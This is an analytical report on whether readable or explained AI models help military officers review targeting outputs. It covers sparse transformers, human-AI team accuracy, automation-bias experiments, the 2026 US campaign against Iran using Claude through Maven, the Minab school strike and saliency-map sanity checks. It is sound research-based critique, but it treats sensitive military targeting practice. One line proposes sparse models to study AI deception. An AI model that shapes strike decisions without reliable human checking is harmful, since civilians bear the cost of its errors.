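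A simple model is much less likely to perform as well as a complex one when the input is raw pixels or words. No single pixel shows whether an image contains a launcher, so a model has to build features from thousands of pixels before it can decide. Many networks may still perform almost equally well, but there is no guarantee that any of them is simple.

A large Rashomon set, meaning many models with nearly equal accuracy, also carries a risk. Two models may have identical test scores even though one recognizes launchers by the tube and the other by the surrounding walls. If the enemy moves its launchers into an orchard, the second model will probably fail. The test scores give no reason to prefer the first model, but someone who can read both will choose it. This may be the best military argument for readable models, since it applies even when they are no more accurate on the test.

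### Images

Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there. Her evidence that readable networks can match the accuracy of ordinary ones is one general statement that prototype networks so far have been "approximately as accurate" as the networks they were made from. She gives no scores with it, and "approximately" could cover the three-point gap that decides the example at the end of this section. She also says prototype networks are harder to train.

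Her illustrations are photographs of birds, with the head, throat and feathers clearly visible. In a satellite image at 30 centimetres per pixel, a 12-metre truck is 40 pixels long, and its wheels don't show from directly overhead. The image may show too few recognisable parts for "this looks like that" to mean much to the officer. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so two patches that it matches may not look alike to a person, or may match because of a shadow.

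Concept-bottleneck models can lose accuracy because their second stage receives only the listed concepts, not anything else in the image that would have helped. The loss may be negligible if the list is complete and the camera can capture everything on it. But if the most reliable sign of a launcher is a texture that nobody has a word for, the concept model can't use it, while an ordinary network will. Adding unnamed concepts would recover the accuracy but make the model opaque again. Labelling also costs more, since someone has to mark every training picture for wheels, tubes and banks as well as for launchers.

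A supplier who says a readable image classifier would be less accurate may well be right, but should be able to show how much less accurate by testing both models on the same pictures. Neither DARPA's chart nor Rudin's sentence about prototypes can replace that measurement.

### Language

Language models perform much worse when they are built to be readable. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to be readable from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero, so each internal unit was connected to just a few others.

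The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they removed units by freezing them at their average values until only the smallest circuit that could still do the task remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal overall ability. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed, which is good evidence that the model relied on that circuit for the task.

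One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another records which kind of mark it was, and a later component copies that information to the end. Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. This happened, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

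Testers of military software would like to make that kind of prediction, using knowledge of how a model operates to identify a failure that no test has yet revealed. But a readable model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than an ordinary model of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues say such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. Analyzing them was also slow. Each of the three circuits the team studied closely took a researcher about a day, even though the circuits handled punctuation and variable types and were chosen because they looked simple.

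*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended this result, finding that a substantial share of the non-zero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that larger sparse models offer a better trade-off between ability and readability, but are still difficult to keep readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading language models have many thousands of times more.

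Gao and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of performance by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In a first trial, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened and carried the change across the bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to use the other mark. They propose building a sparse model of this kind for one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. For now, capable language models remain opaque, and a headquarters that wants to use one has to accept that.

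### Counting the officer as well as the model

All of these comparisons score the model alone, but in a decision-support system a person reviews the output. What matters then is how often the two together are right. Let $a$ be the share of outputs the model gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that the officer catches, and $r$ the share of its correct outputs that the officer wrongly rejects. The team is right in a proportion

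$$a(1-r) + (1-a)c$$

of cases. Suppose an opaque model is right 95% of the time and its officer, with little to go on, catches 10% of its errors. A readable model is right only 92% of the time, but its officer catches half the errors. Both officers wrongly reject 1% of correct outputs. The first two rows of the table show the results, and the other two change one assumption each. (All the figures are invented.)

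| Team | Model right | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 95% | 10% | 1% | 94.6% |
| Readable model | 92% | 50% | 1% | 95.1% |
| Readable model, more suspicious officer | 92% | 50% | 2% | 94.2% |
| Opaque model, better-trained officer | 95% | 25% | 1% | 95.3% |

The officer makes fewer mistakes overall with the readable model, even though that model is less accurate on its own. In 1,000 cases, the opaque model makes 50 errors and the officer misses 45 of them, while the readable model makes 80 and the officer misses 40. Reviewing the opaque model's outputs makes the results slightly worse, because the officer catches five errors but wrongly rejects 1% of the 950 correct outputs, or about 10.

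The advantage is fragile, however. The readable model does better only if its officer catches more than about 43% of its errors, over four times the rate assumed for the opaque one. It does worse if reading the model makes the officer slightly too suspicious and wrong rejections rise from 1% to 2%. It also does worse if training or a second source of intelligence, roughly what Wood would recommend, lets the other officer catch a quarter of the opaque model's errors. The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight, although striking a fuel tanker is very different from missing a launcher.

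The threshold depends heavily on the gap in accuracy. If the readable model were right 94% of the time, the officer using it would need to catch only about 25% of its errors. If it matched the opaque model, as readable models often nearly do on tabular data, catching anything above 10% would be enough. Experiments on people are needed to test whether officers catch more errors when they can see a model's reasons. The 50% figure is the most optimistic assumption in the example.

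## Whether explanations help operators decide better

In the example of team accuracy, the readable model did better only because its officer caught half of its errors. Researchers measure this catch rate by planting mistakes in a machine's advice and counting how often people accept them. Most of the results are discouraging, because people who see an explanation tend to accept more of the machine's advice, including wrong advice, unless the explanation makes a mistake easy to spot.

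### Counting two kinds of error

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An officer relies on the system too much if they approve a strike on a fuel tanker because the classifier labeled it a launcher, and too little if they dismiss a correct alert about a real launcher. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to mistakes like the tanker strike. It can also lead officers to overlook a real launcher because the machine raised no alert. An explanation is unlikely to help in that case because there is no output to explain.

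In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to three groups. One group does the task alone, another also sees the AI's answer, and the third sees the answer with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count separately how often people accept right and wrong advice. They need the group working alone because someone who accepts wrong advice might have made the same mistake unaided. Some researchers instead have each person answer, see the advice, and then answer again, which shows directly who changed their mind.

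The separate counts matter because a team's overall accuracy can rise while its human member gets worse at catching errors. The figures below are invented and assume a yes-or-no output, so rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Team right when the AI is right 80% of the time | Team right when the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
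| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| With explanation | 92% | 35% | 80.6% | 69.2% |

Here the explanation has only made people more likely to agree with the model. When the model is usually right, this makes the team more accurate overall, even though it misses more of the model's errors. If the enemy then moves its launchers into orchards and the model's accuracy drops to 60%, the same habit makes the team less accurate. An army that measured only overall accuracy on its home test range would pick the wrong design for the field.

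Many researchers ask users for their opinions in addition to, or instead of, counting their errors. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, cites an earlier review in which the questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. But users can dislike the designs that help them most. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested interfaces that made people think before they accepted the AI's answer, for instance by having them decide first. These reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A procurement office that chose an interface based on officers' preferences might well buy one that leads them to over-rely on the AI.

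### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. There, anything that makes people follow the AI more often looks like an improvement. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate: judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test.

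A person and an AI working together outperformed either one alone on some of these tasks, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This supports Wood's warning about false confidence, at least for reviews and logic puzzles.

A readable model can also make errors harder to catch, which is a more direct problem for Rudin's proposal. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula that used either two features or eight. Some people could see how much each feature added to the price, while others saw only the inputs and the result. The models were otherwise identical.

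People who saw the short formula were better at predicting what the model would say, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with an odd combination of rooms. The researchers suspected information overload, since people studying the numbers in the formula may not have noticed that the apartment was unusual.

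The last section's example assumed that an officer with a points table would catch five times as many errors as an officer without one. In these experiments, participants who could see the model's calculation caught fewer errors than those who couldn't. The experiments used apartment prices, and an officer who knows launchers would bring knowledge that these participants lacked. Still, a supplier can't assume that a points table will help officers catch errors. If information overload caused the participants to miss errors, an alert that an input is unusual, like the warning about a rare camera angle, may be more useful than showing the whole calculation.

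In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation ($g = -0.23$, 95% confidence interval $-0.39$ to $-0.07$). They usually did better than people working without AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and adding an explanation made no significant difference.

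The same meta-analysis found that teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%, which puts Maven in the first group. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. If a classifier comes to outperform its reviewers, their review becomes more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it, unless something helps them tell which outputs to overrule. Armies have legal reasons to keep a person in the decision anyway, so their practical problem is how to help reviewers make that judgement.

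### Errors that are cheap to check

Some explanations reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that people decide whether to check a machine by weighing the effort against the benefit. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

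Explanations made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes, because people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could check the AI's answer. On hard mazes, a drawn path to the proposed exit let people see where the route ran through a wall, which was much quicker than solving the maze, and people shown the path accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and higher pay for correct answers also affected how much people over-relied on the AI. The researchers suggest that many earlier explanations failed because they didn't make checking much easier.

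In a simplified form, a person will check an output when

$$p \times V > k$$

where $p$ is the chance, in that person's estimation, that the output is wrong, $V$ is the value of catching the error, and $k$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a headquarters would spend 40 staff hours to prevent one mistaken strike, and believes that 5% of the classifier's alerts are wrong. Checking is then worth up to two hours per alert. If a full check takes three hours, nobody does it. An explanation that identifies the one doubtful feature, and so cuts the check to 30 minutes, makes checking worthwhile.

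But an explanation can also change $p$. If a fluent explanation convinces the staff that only 1% of alerts are wrong, a check is worth only 24 minutes, so they skip even the short check. The same explanation can make checking quicker and make staff less willing to check, and the result depends on which effect is larger. This may explain why DARPA's programme reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, while Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept wrong answers.

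Fok and Weld (2024) reviewed this literature in *In Search of Verifiability* and concluded that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. By that test, the explanations given to the officer looking at the truck would differ considerably in value. The officer can zoom in on the picture to check "tube longer than eight metres" and see that the tube is a crane boom. The date of a database entry takes a second to read and shows exactly what to renew. A saliency map that marks the truck's bed in red is much harder to use, because the red patch is consistent with a launcher, a crane or a load of pipes.

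An explanation can be easy to check against the picture and still be wrong about how the model reached its score. Suppose a classifier flags a truck as a target and the explanation cites a tube on it. If the tube is there, the officer will confirm it and approve the strike, even if the score was actually based on a wall in the picture. This does no harm in the case of that truck, because the tube is good evidence whatever the classifier used. The harm comes later, when staff take a run of confirmed tubes as proof that the classifier relies on tubes.

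### Explanations written by language models

Language models produce long, fluent and specific explanations, and experiments on them repeat the older pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched people think aloud as they used a language model to answer factual questions, then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 participants. Supporting details made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies within the explanation reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

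Sources fit the argument about easy checks, because a reader can open them. Inconsistencies are flaws in the writing, but they help by warning the reader of an error. Developers who polish a model's prose may remove this warning without correcting the error.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra words did not make the answers more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal estimate of its confidence. A headquarters could adopt this change in wording fairly easily, provided the model's internal estimate was sound.

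Having the model argue both sides may also help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had 80 crowd workers judge factual claims using either retrieved passages or a model's explanation. People worked faster with the explanations and did about as well overall, but they relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. This over-reliance fell when the model argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, though the two-sided version still did not significantly beat the retrieved passages. For the truck, this suggests showing the officer the radio intercept itself before a summary of it.

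Two features of military use could make the problem worse. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will defer to articulate recommendations that come with precise coordinates and a ranked list. Probasco and colleagues are concerned about products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to drones. They expect a conversational interface to encourage operators to treat the software like a human companion and use it for tasks on which nobody has tested it. An operator who has seen the software summarise reports well has learned little about how well it picks targets.

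### Friend or foe

Fewer experiments use military tasks. The largest is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered study of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Some received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and the researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

People with the least experience with AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty and the description of the adviser also affected people's behaviour.

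If the same curve holds for soldiers, a half-day course could leave them worse off than no course, by making them familiar with the software but not with its faults. The study can't settle this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew instead of training them, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways from people who know a little. The study does give a reason to test operators after training instead of only counting their training hours.

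In the experiment closest to using a real weapon, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each cadet played a gunner with a remote weapon, 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In clips of about 20 seconds, a person came into view with a firearm, a camera or a phone, and the cadet decided whether to shoot. Mock AI labels named the object correctly in some clips and wrongly in others, and the rest had no label.

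Fifty-four cadets saw clear footage. When the labels turned out to make no difference, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips and ran them again with 27 new cadets. The labels still had no statistically significant effect. With clear footage, cadets decided correctly 78.6% of the time with a correct label, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with a wrong one. With blurred footage they actually did best with wrong labels, at 72.2%, against 69.4% with correct labels and 66.7% with none. (The paper gives these as results for one of its two sets of clips, but they average to its totals for both.)

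The researchers conclude that some of the worry and some of the optimism about such labels are premature. That is reasonable for the conditions they tested, but those conditions were unusual. The labels were wrong about half the time, so they carried no information, and the cadets who ignored them were right to do so. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake. An officer whose classifier is right 95% of the time may go weeks without seeing an error, and the experiment has little bearing on how closely that officer will look at the next alert. The researchers propose setting the AI's reliability at 80% in future work.

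The second round was also small. Twenty-seven cadets each saw 12 clips and made 324 decisions in total, or 108 for each kind of label. With samples of that size, two conditions have to differ by about 12 percentage points before the difference can be distinguished from chance, so a real effect of five or ten points could have gone undetected.

Some of the cadets' other results are more worrying than those on labels. According to the paper's model, cadets who saw a clip of a person in military clothing raising an oddly shaped camera, with a wrong label, correctly held fire only 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage. Cadets remained highly confident even when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred footage than with clear. Their accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable, since with blurred footage they reported that wrong labels had harmed their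 decisions in 45% of cases, although the decisions showed no such effect.

The labels gave no reasons, like the output "launcher" on its own, so the experiment doesn't test explanations. It does show how such a test could work with military participants, and how much the result depends on the choice of error rate.

### Cadets, crowd workers and officers

Most participants in these studies were crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments. They had no expertise in the task, nobody died if they were wrong, and they used the system for less than an hour. An officer knows what a launcher looks like, which should help the officer catch errors. But the officer may also be tired, outranked by someone who wants the strike, and accustomed to a system that was right the last 200 times.

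Studies of other professionals suggest that expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% in the least experienced group and about 45% in the most experienced. In a flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), professional airline pilots also missed events that the automation failed to report and acted on false alerts.

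Studies of crowd workers are therefore a fair guide to how explanations can help or fail, whether by overloading people, persuading them, or making the system's output easy to check. But their percentages are not a reliable estimate for a military headquarters. The Australian cadets are a better match, since they came from all three services and most knew the card that set out their rules for opening fire. However, only four of the 81 reported combat experience, and their task was to shoot or hold fire within seconds, which is not much like approving a list of targets. An armed force that wants to know how many errors its officers catch will have to plant errors in its own system and count how many they find.

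### Eighty-six seconds per target

The US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how little time such officers may have. Kane and Chaudhry, citing The Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, at more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI tools also synthesised intelligence and helped build strike packages (the combinations of aircraft and weapons for an attack).

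A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That doesn't mean each target got 86 seconds of attention, because several teams can work at once. With $n$ teams and $N$ targets a day, each target gets

$$\frac{86{,}400 \times n}{N} \text{ seconds}$$

and 20 teams would have about 29 minutes each. The table applies the same sum to the campaign's average of 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and to the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly process. Its last column turns the sum around, and gives the number of teams needed to spend two hours on every target.

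| Targets per day | One every | Time per target with 20 teams | Teams needed for two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 (campaign average) | 4 min 13 s | 84 min | 29 |
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 s | 29 min | 84 |
| 5,000 (reported capacity) | 17 s | 6 min | 417 |

The number of people who reviewed targets is not public, so 20 is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that teams work around the clock and that targets arrive evenly. It could understate the time available, since planners may have vetted fixed sites such as bases long before the war. The danger for those targets is instead that a careful review from years ago has gone out of date.

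Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presented faster targeting as an achievement in testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May. Stanley (2026) said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area had fallen from weeks to hours, while the number of Maven users had grown fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. The time saved is not enough to tell whether the change helps accuracy, because that depends on how the weeks were spent. Software that moves files faster leaves more time for checking if the files used to sit waiting between offices, but less if staff spent the weeks checking them.

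Twenty-nine minutes is enough time to read a page about the truck and compare two images, but probably not to get a drone over the yard. In a faster campaign, the officer therefore has to depend more on what is already on the screen, and it matters more whether an explanation exposes errors or merely reassures.

### What human approval is worth

According to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, responded to concerns about AI by saying that humans make the final decisions on targets. He also confirmed that US forces use advanced AI to process vast amounts of data.

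On 16 September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval might not ensure human control over decisions involving AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They were probably speaking at the hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. That hearing's five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts.

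The experiments partly support the witnesses. A person who can reject an output may still accept nearly all the wrong ones, and the radiologists often did so even though no one was hurrying them. No one outside the Pentagon knows whether American officers do the same, because an officer's signature on a strike does not show how many errors that officer would have caught. Congress has struggled to learn even the basic facts. During the campaign, the leaders of the House defence committees did not know how the military was using AI on Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

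### The school in Minab

The campaign's deadliest known mistake was the strike on the girls' school in Minab on the first day. Counts of the dead range from at least 165 to about 175, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike, which used a Tomahawk missile, and had pointed to outdated data as a possible cause. People familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that the cause was probably an intelligence error, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

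Outside investigators reached compatible conclusions. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the adjacent compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. This makes a stray missile unlikely and suggests that someone chose the building as a target. Amnesty's report and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) both consider the strike evidence that US forces failed to take all feasible precautions.

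The US military then opened a formal investigation, with interviews of everyone from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* noted that five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released findings. In September, *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, attributed the quoted phrase to officials involved in the internal inquiry and reported that US officials had known within hours that their forces were responsible. Iran is a party to the war, so PressTV's account needs independent confirmation.

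AI's part in the strike remains unconfirmed, according to Newswav. The Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets in the same campaign, so the school's entry may have passed through it. But a planner with a paper list could have made the same mistake from the same old record. (In another case the US military has acknowledged that AI assisted a strike. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified a civilian it killed, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, although assistance from AI does not show that an AI error caused the death.)

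Reporting since March concerns people more than software. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, the military already had the most useful explanation, that the data was years old, and went ahead with the strike without re-verifying it.

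## Checking explanations of image and sensor classifiers

An officer can check an explanation against the picture, for example by zooming in to see whether the truck has a tube. Checking it against the classifier is harder because there is no record of what actually determined its output, so researchers use indirect tests. Several popular explanation methods fail these tests, and a method that does well on one test often does badly on another.

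Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, wrote that researchers often confuse faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its output) with plausibility (whether it convinces people), and proposed rules for testing faithfulness alone. One rule is that testers should not ask people whether an explanation looks right. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so an officer judging a saliency map can only compare it with their own idea of how to recognise a launcher. That officer would accept a map highlighting the tube and reject one highlighting the wall, even if the classifier had relied on the wall.

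Testers should not infer that an explanation is faithful to the model from how well users perform with it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that explains a text classifier's answers by highlighting random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those answers and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Experiments on operators can therefore show that an explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify, so testers should check the "tube" output of a concept-bottleneck model as carefully as a saliency map.

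A saliency map can look plausible without explaining why a network chose a label. Rudin shows nearly identical maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same image. Seen alone, the husky map looks like a reasonable account of why the network recognised a dog. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. An officer shown a map for "launcher" could also ask for the map for "fuel tanker" to check whether the two differ.

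### How the methods assign credit

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes one of the simplest saliency maps. It uses the gradient, the rate at which a class score changes as a pixel changes. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the truck's $z$ by 0.02, that pixel's gradient is 2. A single backward pass through the network gives a gradient for each of the 120,000 numbers in the tile. The map shows the largest gradient, ignoring sign, among each pixel's three colour values, so it has 40,000 values.

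A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a classifier's score rises with tube length but levels off at eight metres. Making a 12-metre tube slightly longer doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the tube would change the score greatly.

Integrated Gradients, a later method, gets around this by fading the picture in from a reference image, usually all black, and adding up each pixel's gradients along the way. It then multiplies each total by the difference between the pixel and the reference, so with a black reference, black pixels get no credit. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, call this "baseline blindness". It could be a serious defect for radar images, where a vehicle's dark shadow helps identify it.

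Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted it into a method called SHAP. The idea is to add the features one at a time, record how much each raises the score, and average over every possible order.

Suppose a classifier scores a truck by its heat in an infrared image and by its shape. The score is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with heat alone, 0.5 with shape alone and 0.9 with both.

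| Order | Credit to heat | Credit to shape |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, then shape | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Shape, then heat | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The credits add up to 0.8, the amount by which the two features together raise the score. Heat alone adds 0.2 and shape alone adds 0.4. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present, and Shapley attribution splits it equally between them by convention, not because of anything found inside the model.

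With $n$ features, the credit for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[ f(\text{features before } i \text{, plus } i) - f(\text{features before } i) \big]$$

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the credits add up to the score, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes to depend on it more. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also requires that a faithful attribution's credits correctly predict what happens when someone changes the input. The paper restricts which changes count, and this restriction matters for the deletion test.

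Shapley attribution also depends on how a missing feature is represented. A classifier cannot leave an input blank, so to get the 0.5 for "shape alone", the software has to replace the heat reading with something else. One common shortcut is to use values from other examples, treating the features as independent. The result may be a launcher with the heat pattern of a bus, a combination the classifier was never trained on. The number of model runs also grows quickly, from four for two features to more than a million for 20, so programs either estimate the credits from a sample or group the pixels into a few regions.

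### Scrambling the weights

Everything a classifier has learned is in its weights. If a saliency map stays the same after someone replaces those weights with random numbers, it can't be showing what the classifier learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several methods this way, randomizing the networks' weights layer by layer from the output end and comparing the maps before and after.

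Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer and produces coarse patches of colour. Two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because they produced almost the same map however badly the researchers had damaged the network. Guided Backprop discards negative values while tracing gradients backwards, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a model. Such a method would draw a crisp outline of the truck whether or not the classifier could tell a launcher from a tanker.

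Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks memorised their training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten zero as positive evidence. Inspecting the maps by eye was also unreliable. After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but it differed from the original map in which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

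Newer methods get mixed results on this check. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose maps can resemble edge drawings. SEAMS passed despite this resemblance, because the regions it selected before and after scrambling overlapped by only about 4% on 100 photographs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that another method, SplitLRP, failed because it ranked the pixels almost identically after the researchers scrambled the last three layers.

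The test result can also depend on how testers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map scored 0.963 out of 1 on a common similarity measure after full scrambling, a clear failure by that measure. Yet the tenth of the image it marked as most important had moved almost entirely, with an overlap of 0.109 against 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is better evidence here because smooth maps tend to score high on the first measure whatever they mark.

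Scrambling the weights is an easy check for anyone with access to them, and a clear failure is a good reason to reject a method. A pass is much weaker evidence that the method works. A method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would pass easily, because the speckle would change whenever the weights did.

### Asking for the wrong label

Kavak and Wachinger measured the husky and flute problem by comparing each method's map for the correct label with its map for a random wrong one, on a scale where 1 means the maps are identical. They tested 15 methods on photographs of everyday objects, pets and flowers, using two classifiers and nine measures in all.

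Guided Backprop scored 0.98 and Deconvolution, an older method, scored 0.9999. Yet both usually placed their highest-scoring pixel on the object, as a person would expect. In the table, the scrambling results come from Adebayo and colleagues, and the figures come from Kavak and Wachinger. The deletion column shows how much of the classifier's confidence remains, on average, as testers remove the pixels a map ranks highest, so lower is better.

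| Method | Map changes when weights are scrambled | Similarity to map for a wrong label | Confidence left after deletion | Top pixel on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with signs | Yes | 0.48 | 0.25 | 68% |
| Guided Backprop | No | 0.98 | 0.17 | 84% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No | 0.86 | 0.22 | 91% |
| Integrated Gradients | Partly | 0.61 | 0.26 | 71% |
| Expected Gaussian IG | Not tested | 0.40 | 0.09 | 85% |

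Kavak and Wachinger ran the two "Guided" methods on only one of their classifiers, so small differences between rows mean little. Even so, Guided Grad-CAM had the highest score for pointing to the object but barely responded to the label it was supposed to explain. A buyer who chose a method by how well its maps lined up with vehicles might choose Guided Grad-CAM.

Expected Gaussian IG, which averages Integrated Gradients over several reference images of random noise instead of using a black one, ranked first on seven of the nine measures. The method is Kavak and Wachinger's own, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

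### Deleting what the map marks

If a map correctly identifies the pixels that a classifier relied on, removing them should lower the score quickly. Testers rank the pixels by importance, replace them a few at a time with grey, black or noise, and record the score after each step. Suppose masking the tube cuts the truck's score from 0.9 to 0.3, while masking random patches of the same size cuts it only to 0.85. That is fairly good evidence that the tube mattered. Testers can also remove the least important pixels first, which should hardly change the score, or start with a blank image and add the most important ones.

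These versions of the test should agree about which methods are best, but they often don't. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) compared four methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small images, with funding from the US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence.

 

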